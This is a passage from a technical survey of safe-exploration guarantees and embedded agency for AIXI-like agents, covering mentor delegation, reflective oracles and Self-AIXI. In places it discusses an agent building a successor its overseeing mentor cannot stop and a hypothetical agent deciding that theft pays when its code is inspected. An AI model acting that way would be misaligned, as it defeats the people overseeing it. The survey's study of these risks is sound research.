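Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* closes this gap for a much smaller class of environments. Her agent starts with N hypotheses, each pairing a finite Markov decision process with a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. In every pair, the advisor must be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

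The agent samples a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on its list. If so, the action is safe whichever of these hypotheses is true. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from the advisor's choice. In the heaven-and-hell pair, the agent would delegate the first action, and the advisor would choose the door to heaven.

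Kosoy bounds the agent's regret, which includes all the loss from falling into a trap. With a discount factor γ, the bound on average loss is of the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations is of the order of 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). For an agent that looks about 100 million steps ahead, these expressions give a loss of 1 per cent and 100 delegations. But both bounds also contain a factor that grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so even if every other constant were 1, the bound on the loss would guarantee nothing until the agent looked about 10¹² steps ahead.

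The advisor can be far from expert, as long as it is safe and occasionally does the right thing. For example, in a bandit, which has no traps, an advisor who picks actions at random is sane for a small enough ε. Always copying this advisor would give poor results, but the agent becomes nearly optimal with its help.

### When no situation repeats itself

In a finite Markov decision process, the agent can eventually learn what the mentor does in every state. A robot in the real world may never see the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes each situation by n numbers and assumes *local generalization*. This means that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in another at distance d raises the chance of catastrophe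 by at most L·d, for some constant L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor, if the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections. About half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps is about four in a million.

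The agent can do much better if it knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. One version of this condition requires the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes a learner makes when predicting the mentor if it sees the right answer after each prediction. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It asks for help whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the predicted action.

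In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues use this method to bound the loss of reward as well as the risk of catastrophe. If n = 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, then over a million steps the agent asks the mentor about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake is within a distance of 0.001 of a familiar situation, so together they add about 0.032 to the chance of catastrophe. Even if the agent lost all million rewards in a catastrophe, its expected loss would be only about 32,000, or 3 per cent.

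In general, both the loss of reward and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Divided by T, this gives the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Loss per step and share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until both fall to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
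| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so in practice the guarantee depends on finding a very compact description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest an initial set of data could improve them. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, an unsolved problem.

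Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so if the agent enters hell while the mentor goes to heaven, the regret includes the whole difference in reward. Mentee's second theorem leaves out this loss. But the agent in that theorem learns only from the mentor's actions and never uses its rewards, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it has no way to discover a better policy than the mentor's.

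### Making the agent afraid of anything new

The guarantees of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues don't cover all computable environments. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to this class with a Bayesian agent that is pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards consistently, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

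The agent normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. At step t, it also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly gets longer as t increases. With a discount of 0.9, mentors are in control about 19 per cent of the time around step one million, and less than 0.5 per cent around step 10¹².

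This makes the agent cautious about any event E that has never happened and that a short program can recognise, such as the robot stepping off the edge. The universal prior includes an environment that behaves like the real one until E happens and then gives −L forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this environment, and its program is only slightly longer than the real one's. If L is a million, a probability of about two in a million for this environment is enough to bring the agent's expected value down to −1. An action that causes E would therefore have a value of at most −1, and the agent acts for itself only when it has a better option.

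Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so, provided that L is at least 2^(K(E) + C). Here K(E) is the length of the program that recognises E, and C is a constant. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot itself cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E.

Dogmatic priors deter AIXI from exploring in the same way, through a threat of hell that no evidence contradicts. A dogmatic AIXI never learns that the threat is empty, but this agent can learn it by watching a mentor safely do what it fears. The agent falls short of its best mentor by a noticeable amount on at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. As with Mentee, this comparison starts from the agent's own history, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids traps. Only the separate result about E protects against them.

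The limit on how often the agent hands over control out of fear grows with L. The expected number of such steps is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)), which is about 139 million when L is a million, the discount is 0.9 and the environment has a 20-bit program. Even then, L covers only events for which K(E) + C is less than 20 bits, and C depends on the choice of universal machine. The agent also avoids good novelties as much as bad ones, so it may never achieve a result that is simple to describe but that its mentors cannot achieve. The agent is not computable.

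### How much depends on the mentor?

By the two-door argument, any guarantee against traps that look harmless must rely on outside knowledge, so relying on a mentor is not in itself a flaw in these theorems. The important questions are how much the mentor has to know and how much the agent adds.

Plaut and colleagues' agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, but they acknowledge that this means little if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps without one, and the theorem guarantees the agent no better odds. They think designers should perhaps not build high-stakes systems where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

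Still, avoiding danger is easier than recognising every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated and strange, even if they would not recognise it as dangerous. A mentor who takes over the controls therefore only has to behave normally, whereas a supervisor who can only veto bad actions would have to recognise the danger.

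The mentor must also be safe wherever the agent hands over control, which is harder than being safe only in situations the mentor reached itself. A driver who never crashes on their own journeys may crash if they have to take over from a self-driving car in the middle of a skid. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise this problem, since their mentors take over in situations that other policies created, and they call for research into how feasible it is for mentors never to cause the bad event.

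Plaut (2025) notes in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a capable mentor can be expensive or impractical at scale, and considers an agent that can abstain instead of asking for help. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent can achieve sublinear regret by being cautious when a situation looks unfamiliar. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and sublinear regret is impossible. This approach replaces the mentor with an action known in advance to be harmless, which a car on a motorway does not always have.

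These guarantees depend on a mentor who can already stay safe. Kosoy's result adds the most, because it lets an agent with a safe but mediocre advisor become nearly optimal, though only for a short list of finite environments. Ebtekar and Cohen cover all computable environments, but they guarantee only that the agent will not be the first to do anything simple and disastrous. Even this agent might build a successor that doesn't avoid novel actions, and they warn that a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

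## Which guarantees fail when the agent is part of its environment?

The guarantees so far, including those that rely on a mentor, describe an agent that is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives in the real world, where none of this is true. AIXI is an agent like Alexei, and its guarantees rest on four assumptions that all fail for a physical agent like Emmy.

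### The four Cartesian assumptions

In the AIXI model, the agent and its environment interact only through actions and percepts. The environment is a function from actions to percepts, so there is always a definite answer to what would happen if the agent acted differently. But a physical computer also gives off heat, uses power and contains code that others can read. Two robots may even run the same program. If they face the same choice, they will choose alike, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is then unclear whether the agent controls one robot or two.

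An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can fail at even a trivial choice. Suppose an agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it cannot compute the expected value of taking the $10, because that would require dividing by a probability of zero.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that decides by searching for proofs. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof, it would take the $5, and both halves of S would be true. The second half would be true only because, in logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can prove that a proof of S would make S true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S itself. If it searches for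 long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

As with a dogmatic prior, the agent avoids the better action and so gets no evidence about it. Here, though, the error comes from valid reasoning from an accurate description of the agent itself, and doesn't require a bad prior.

**The guarantees assume that nothing can overwrite the policy.** Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI's actions adapt to its percepts, but its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. In a real computer, heat can flip a bit in memory, an engineer can install new software, and the agent may be able to rewrite itself. The value V(π, ν, h) is calculated as if the agent follows π forever, so it is the wrong quantity for a machine whose program may change.

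**The agent can use more computation than its environment.** No computer can run AIXI, although a program can run or approximate each environment that AIXI considers. A physical agent is smaller than its world, so its memory can't hold a complete model of that world, which would have to include a complete model of the agent itself.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) points out that AIXItl, the computable approximation, is also not among its own hypotheses. It considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, but it needs about t · 2^l steps itself. If l is 1,000, it runs for about 10^301 times as long as the slowest program it considers.

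Some guarantees assume that the true environment has positive prior weight, a condition called the grain of truth. An agent that cannot represent its world does not meet this condition. More memory would not always help, because the agent's model can change the world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players try to win and each can predict the other better than chance.

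### What happens to optimality and regret

Bayes optimality concerns only the agent's beliefs, so it does not require the true environment to be in the class. We could still ask which policy has the highest expected value under a robot's prior. But a policy is a function from histories to actions, whereas the robot's builder has to choose a program. Suppose two programs would choose the same action after every history, but one of them overheats the computer and destroys it within a week. Both programs represent the same policy and so have the same value, but the builder should prefer the one that doesn't destroy the computer.

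In the online discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, one commenter argued that ideals of this kind are no use to an embedded agent. Theorists define the ideal as searching a whole set of practical strategies for the best one, but that search is not itself practical, and any real agent is just one member of the set. Another commenter replied that searching the whole game tree in chess is also impractical, yet searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The first answered that many methods approach the same optimum given unlimited resources, so the optimum does not explain why some do better than others with limited resources. This seems right, since we judge a chess method by whether it wins games, even if the ideal suggested it.

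Asymptotic optimality assumes that reward depends only on what the agent does. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that this assumption fails once the environment contains the agent's code. For any agent, there is then an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Lattimore and Hutter's hostile environment had to run the agent's policy to determine which action to punish, so it defeated only computable policies. Orseau and Ring's environment only has to recognise the agent's code, and no choice of actions can raise the agent's reward.

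Exploration also becomes less informative. AIQI relies on occasional random actions to learn what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent of this kind applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only when its random number generator selects that action, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may dismiss it as a one-off. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

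Two assumptions behind regret bounds fail when the agent is part of its environment. The proofs for algorithms such as UCRL2 assume that the true environment belongs to a known class. Vanessa Kosoy explained in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she helped develop infra-Bayesianism, an alternative theory for situations where this assumption is unavailable. Regret bounds for agents without a mentor also require every mistake to be reversible. But a physical agent can wreck the computer it runs on and cannot repair the damage afterwards, so every embedded agent faces at least one trap unless someone else repairs the computer.

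### Is the loss of accurate prediction more serious?

Losing these guarantees might not matter much for an embedded agent, since each was already weak or conditional for a Cartesian agent. Losing the guarantee for on-policy prediction seems worse, because AIXI's predictions of what happens when it follows its own policy converge to the truth whichever universal prior it uses.

This convergence requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's class of environments must include the true one. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so a world that contains AIXI lies outside that class and the convergence theorem does not apply. This does not prove that AIXI's predictions would go wrong. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct embedded version of AIXI fails.

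One part of the guarantee, the bound on total log loss, holds even without a grain of truth, because it applies to every sequence, whatever produced it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI need only assume that every rival predictor is computable, not that the world is.

However, an agent can match all its rivals and still be wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and initially gives them equal weight. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent favours one hypothesis by about 2^100 to 1. With probability 1, the agent will forever alternate between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant list such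 endless oscillation among the problems that can arise without a grain of truth, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken beliefs about causes.

Suppose that at every step the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.6 and a bet that gives 1 if it predicts the toss correctly, then sees the result. On all but a vanishing share of steps, it bets on the side it currently favours. It expects about 0.667 from each bet but gets only 0.5 on average. If its prior contained a grain of truth, on-policy convergence would rule out such a lasting overestimate.

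AIXI would be less affected than this agent because AIXI's model class is so large. A robot's model class is much smaller, so it gives less protection.

The argument from incomputability is correct for AIXI, which nobody can build. The robot also loses its grain of truth, but because its computer is too small. A computer running an approximation to AIXI is computable, so a world that contains it can belong to the universal class, but the computer can't consider models as large as that world.

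Losing on-policy convergence is serious because an embedded agent can no longer count on its forecasts converging to the truth. If it can apply Bayes' rule to its list of models, its forecasts will still be nearly as good, in total, as those of the best model it can consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats restoring the grain of truth as a central challenge for a theory of embedded agents, and uses reflective oracles to do so.

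### Would AIXI drop an anvil on its own computer?

In the best-known thought experiment warning about Cartesian agents, AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI controls the robot that carries this computer. The robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and nothing has ever damaged the computer. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot represent the real danger, because its equation assumes that all its future actions will result from the same undamaged reasoning. It might even expect to act more freely without a clumsy body.

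Let p be the probability that AIXI gives to receiving no reward ever again after the blow, and q the probability that it gives to full reward forever. Otherwise it expects 0.5 per step, as before. Dropping the anvil is then worth

q + 0.5 · (1 − p − q),

which is more than 0.5 whenever q is greater than p. AIXI therefore drops the anvil if it thinks heaven is likelier than hell.

AIXI can represent the hell in this calculation. Its class includes environments in which, after the blow, the camera shows only black, the reward stays at 0 and no action has any effect. An agent that believes in such an environment will choose the same actions as one that believes the blow would kill it. Whether AIXI avoids the blow depends on how much weight it gives these environments before it picks up the anvil.

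AIXI could learn to predict the effects of its own destruction from smaller accidents. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share data. Whenever one machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place, and it could infer from this what would happen if it lost all of them.

Cole Wyeth suggests that AIXI could also learn from pain. Engineers could fit the robot with sensors that reduce its reward whenever its body is at risk. AIXI would learn to avoid whatever lowers its reward, without needing to know what its body is. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know they have bodies, so humans may also rely heavily on pain to avoid injury. Wyeth accepts that the engineers would have to protect the robot until it had learned enough.

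Pain is not a complete solution. With a discount of 0.9, pain that lowers the reward to 0 for one step will not deter an agent that expects more than about 0.56 per step afterwards. Bensinger adds that some dangers give no warning. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliff edges, where one wrong movement can be fatal. Engineers also cannot train the robot to fear dangers they have not thought of. If a person punishes AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI may learn that it is not punished when it is alone, and go to the edge then. Built-in sensors would still work without a supervisor, but AIXI might learn that broken sensors cause no pain.

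Bensinger distinguishes mistakes caused by a lack of data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. A newborn who had never seen anything crushed might drop an anvil on itself out of ignorance. He thinks AIXI's mistake comes from its prior, because AIXI could watch an identical machine being crushed without concluding that it was itself the same kind of thing.

Much of the danger comes from ignorance and would remain even if AIXI knew that it was a computer. It could still misjudge whether it would survive a particular upgrade, and it would have only one chance to find out. Dropping an anvil on itself is like walking off a cliff in this way, and similar precautions apply. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is designed to leave such untried actions to a mentor. The Cartesian assumption makes the problem worse because AIXI has to learn that darkness follows when computers are crushed as a pattern it has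 no explanation for, whereas a person can infer the same thing from someone else's accident.

### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. In their *space-embedded* model, the environment stores the agent's code and memory and can change both, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each time step, the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines which program runs next.

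In their *space-time-embedded* model, the environment runs the code as well. The agent begins as a string of bits π₁, and πₜ is whatever the environment has turned it into by step t. With ρ for the designer's beliefs about the universe, u for a utility between 0 and 1, and discount weights γₜ that sum to 1, the value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible πₜ. The optimal agent is the starting string of at most l bits with the highest value V(π₁). The formula contains no separate actions or percepts, and it needs no explicit limit on computing time because the environment determines how much computation takes place.

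Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may have to learn to dodge gliders, and it may drift away from its original cells. It doesn't need to contain any representation of its goal.

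This definition gives "optimal" a clear meaning for a mortal agent with limited resources, because there are finitely many strings of at most l bits and so one of them has the highest value. But Orseau and Ring write that only the programmers who pick π₁, not the agent, make a genuine choice, although the programmers are themselves part of the universe. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside, a position an embedded agent cannot occupy.

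Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The model does not specify what the agent observes, how the agent learns or which part of the universe is the agent, so it is hard to see what one could prove about the optimal string without adding assumptions about ρ.

The optimal string also depends on ρ at least as much as AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal distribution for ρ, and the mixing argument behind the dogmatic prior works here too. For any string, even one that does nothing, ρ can give 99.9 per cent of its weight to a universe that keeps the heart intact if the agent starts as that string and destroys it otherwise. That string then has a value of at least 0.999, and every other string has a value of at most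 0.001.

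## What have embedded versions of AIXI been proved to do?

Other researchers have changed AIXI less drastically than Orseau and Ring did, by making it predict its own actions or by letting it consider worlds that contain agents like itself. The resulting agents all need unlimited computing power. The best of them regain AIXI's guarantee of accurate on-policy prediction, and some that explore at random also become nearly optimal in the long run.

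### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to apply one universal mixture to the whole history of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and predict only the percepts, whereas joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict the actions. The agent's own choices therefore become evidence about which hypothesis is true.

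Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. In one, the world is generous and the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.9. In the other, the world is harsh and that probability is 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates action 1, its probability for the generous world rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the action does not affect the world in either hypothesis. *Evidential decision theory* values actions in this way, as evidence about the world, whereas *causal decision theory* counts only their effects.

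Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so the class may not contain one that predicts them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether the mixture still learns to predict the percepts in the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

It can fail even in a very simple environment, where the agent observes nothing and the reward repeats the latest action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the mixture infinitely often gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, then after 100 such failures the mixture has given the whole sequence of rewards a probability below 0.00003, and this probability shrinks towards zero as the failures continue.

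AIXI's own mixture cannot fail like this, because the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment. If that weight is 1/256, the mixture can give the correct reward a probability of 0.9 or less at most 52 times.

The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and *normalising* corrects this by dividing each of them by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Comparing the two theorems shows why the original mixture fails in the copying environment. The wrong reward's share of the probability tends to zero after normalisation, so the original mixture was assigning the missing probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong reward.

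The positive result gives no rate, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with randomness, although the question is open. It also covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so it does not show that the agent chooses well. The negative result matters only if joint AIXI would produce a bad sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether it would. An agent that settled on action 1 in the copying environment would produce a computable sequence, which the mixture learns to predict.

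Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that reweights its hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts. It gives any percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it inherits AIXI's bound on prediction errors. But it no longer gives a hypothesis more weight for predicting the agent's actions, which was much of the purpose of the joint approach.

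### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

Joint AIXI is hard to analyse because it lies outside its own class of hypotheses. Adding agents like it to the class does not work, because two agents that try to simulate each other never finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) by using an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run.

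A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program T, given a particular input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a number between 0 and 1. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. T can itself consult the oracle, even about T.

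Such an oracle could not exist without the random answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite "yes" would make the program output 0, and a definite "no" would make it output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The only consistent choice is q = 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

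Some programs run forever without output. The oracle answers as if their missing probability belonged to the possible outputs, divided among them in a fixed way. Every program therefore defines a complete probability distribution. Another program can work out the probabilities by asking about different values of p. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about a thousandth.

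Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that no program can use the oracle to decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, because the oracle's random answers hide too much information.

### Putting the agent into its own class

The next step is to widen the agent's class to every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show how a program with the same oracle can then compute an optimal policy. The program first estimates the value of each action to any desired precision, by looking far enough ahead that discounting makes later rewards negligible.

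Ties are the remaining obstacle, because no finite precision can establish that two values are equal. To choose between actions α and β, the agent writes a program that outputs α with probability

½ · (1 + V(α) − V(β)),

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. If α is worth 0.6 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says "yes" and the agent takes α. If the two values are equal, the oracle can answer at random, but then both actions are optimal anyway.

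The class of worlds that a Bayes-optimal agent considers can therefore include worlds that contain the agent itself. Leike proved this for every prior that a program can approximate from below. The agent regains its grain of truth, so its on-policy forecasts converge to the truth even in a world with other agents as powerful as itself.

Leike and colleagues also found a reflective oracle that is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, but there is no way to tell how close a guess is. At stage k, the program considers tables of rounded answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and discards any table that contradicts itself. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, so the method has no practical use. In principle, one could run an agent that uses this oracle and stop it at any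 time to get its best guess so far. Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody has proved anything as good for AIXI itself.

With the grain of truth restored, Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players repeat a known game forever and give positive weight to every strategy in the class, their play eventually looks almost like an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Players who care mainly about the next round come to choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never has a positive reason to choose at random. The players become exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle breaks the tie.

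An earlier impossibility theorem seemed to rule this out, because players will almost never be exactly indifferent if a tiny random amount is added to each payoff. Wyeth and colleagues reply that these amounts are arbitrary real numbers, whereas their class is countable. They also argue that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

If the players don't know the game either but all use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1. Bayes-optimal players have no such guarantee.

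These results all require the players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is less troubling for a single agent that predicts itself, because its environment does not have to use the oracle.

### Self-AIXI and the trouble with trusting oneself

A Bayes-optimal agent with a reflective oracle still plans as if it will control all its future actions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replaced this planning with prediction. Their agent, *Self-AIXI*, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be following. It takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward if it afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour that ζ predicted, and ζ learns from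 each choice, so improvements can accumulate.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the highest possible value, both measured under AIXI's Bayesian mixture ξ, tends to zero. Self-AIXI's performance therefore approaches AIXI's by the same measure, which depends on the prior. In tests of practical approximations, self-prediction beat planning in three environments and equalled it in two.

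The proof relies on two assumptions that later authors questioned. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues gave no interesting class of policies for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct one.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", is harder to defend. An agent's *shortfall* is the difference between the best attainable value and the value of carrying on as predicted. The assumption limits the ratio of the expected shortfall after the worst possible next action to the expected shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. With a discount of 0.9, this ratio must be less than about 1.11. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion".

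He illustrates the problem with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach a better island nearby. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.4 probability that it would swim after jumping in, jumping looks worse than staying, so it stays. In fact it would swim, because swimming is the better choice once it is in the water. But it never jumps, so it never sees evidence that would correct its prediction.

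If we ignore the time spent in the water, the agent's shortfall by its own forecasts is 0.5 on land and 0.6 in the water. The ratio is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1.11. AIXI would not have this problem if it knew the same facts about the water, because it would plan to swim.

Kim and Lee removed the need for this assumption by making Self-AIXI take random actions at a fixed rate τ. An agent on the island that explores this way will eventually jump and see itself swim. As with AIQI, accurate on-policy forecasts eventually make the forecasts for other sequences of actions accurate too. The error for any sequence of m actions is at most twice the on-policy error times (A/τ)^m, where A is the number of available actions. For three steps, two actions and τ = 0.001, (A/τ)^m is 8 billion.

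Unlike AIXI, the modified agent is ε-optimal in the long run in every environment of its class. It still needs a grain of truth about both its environment and itself, and it also faces the risks of exploring at a fixed rate. If the crossing takes 100 steps and one of the two actions available at each step drowns the agent, it will drown on about 5 per cent of its crossings from random choices alone.

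### When an agent's choice is evidence about others

Self-AIXI's prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Each hypothesis is a *universe* that contains the agent and generates both its actions and its percepts. The agent can therefore learn that similar agents tend to act as it does.

The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the opponent does. But if the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the other copy making the same choice, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for cooperating and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1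 × 1 = 0.28 for defecting, so it cooperates.

The paper's main theorem on behaviour assumes a grain of truth. Under this assumption, the agents converge to an ε-*subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a class that contains every computable universe and satisfies the assumption.

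Another theorem shows that, under a prior that favours simple universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe, because universes with similar agents have shorter programs. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, adding a second copy to the universe takes only a few bits more, whereas adding an unrelated agent of the same complexity takes about another 1,000.

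The paper also defines an *embedded equilibrium*, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium that depends on how similar the agents really are rather than on what they believe. The paper's convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind, which seems to permit lasting mistakes. For example, two agents could defect forever because each wrongly expects that the other would defect even if it cooperated, and neither ever cooperates and learns otherwise.

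Wyeth proposes a similar agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, which predicts the whole history with one mixture and a reflective oracle but looks only one step ahead when choosing an action. He shows that starting such an agent with one joint mixture or with separate mixtures for its policy and its environment makes little difference. Either approach gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. So the agent can learn whether there is a boundary between itself and the world, whichever assumption it starts with.

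In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its own actions, can learn that it tends to misbehave there and stay out. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 had to divide by zero when it considered an action it was sure not to take. Self-reflective AIXI avoids this because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens when these probabilities become extremely small.

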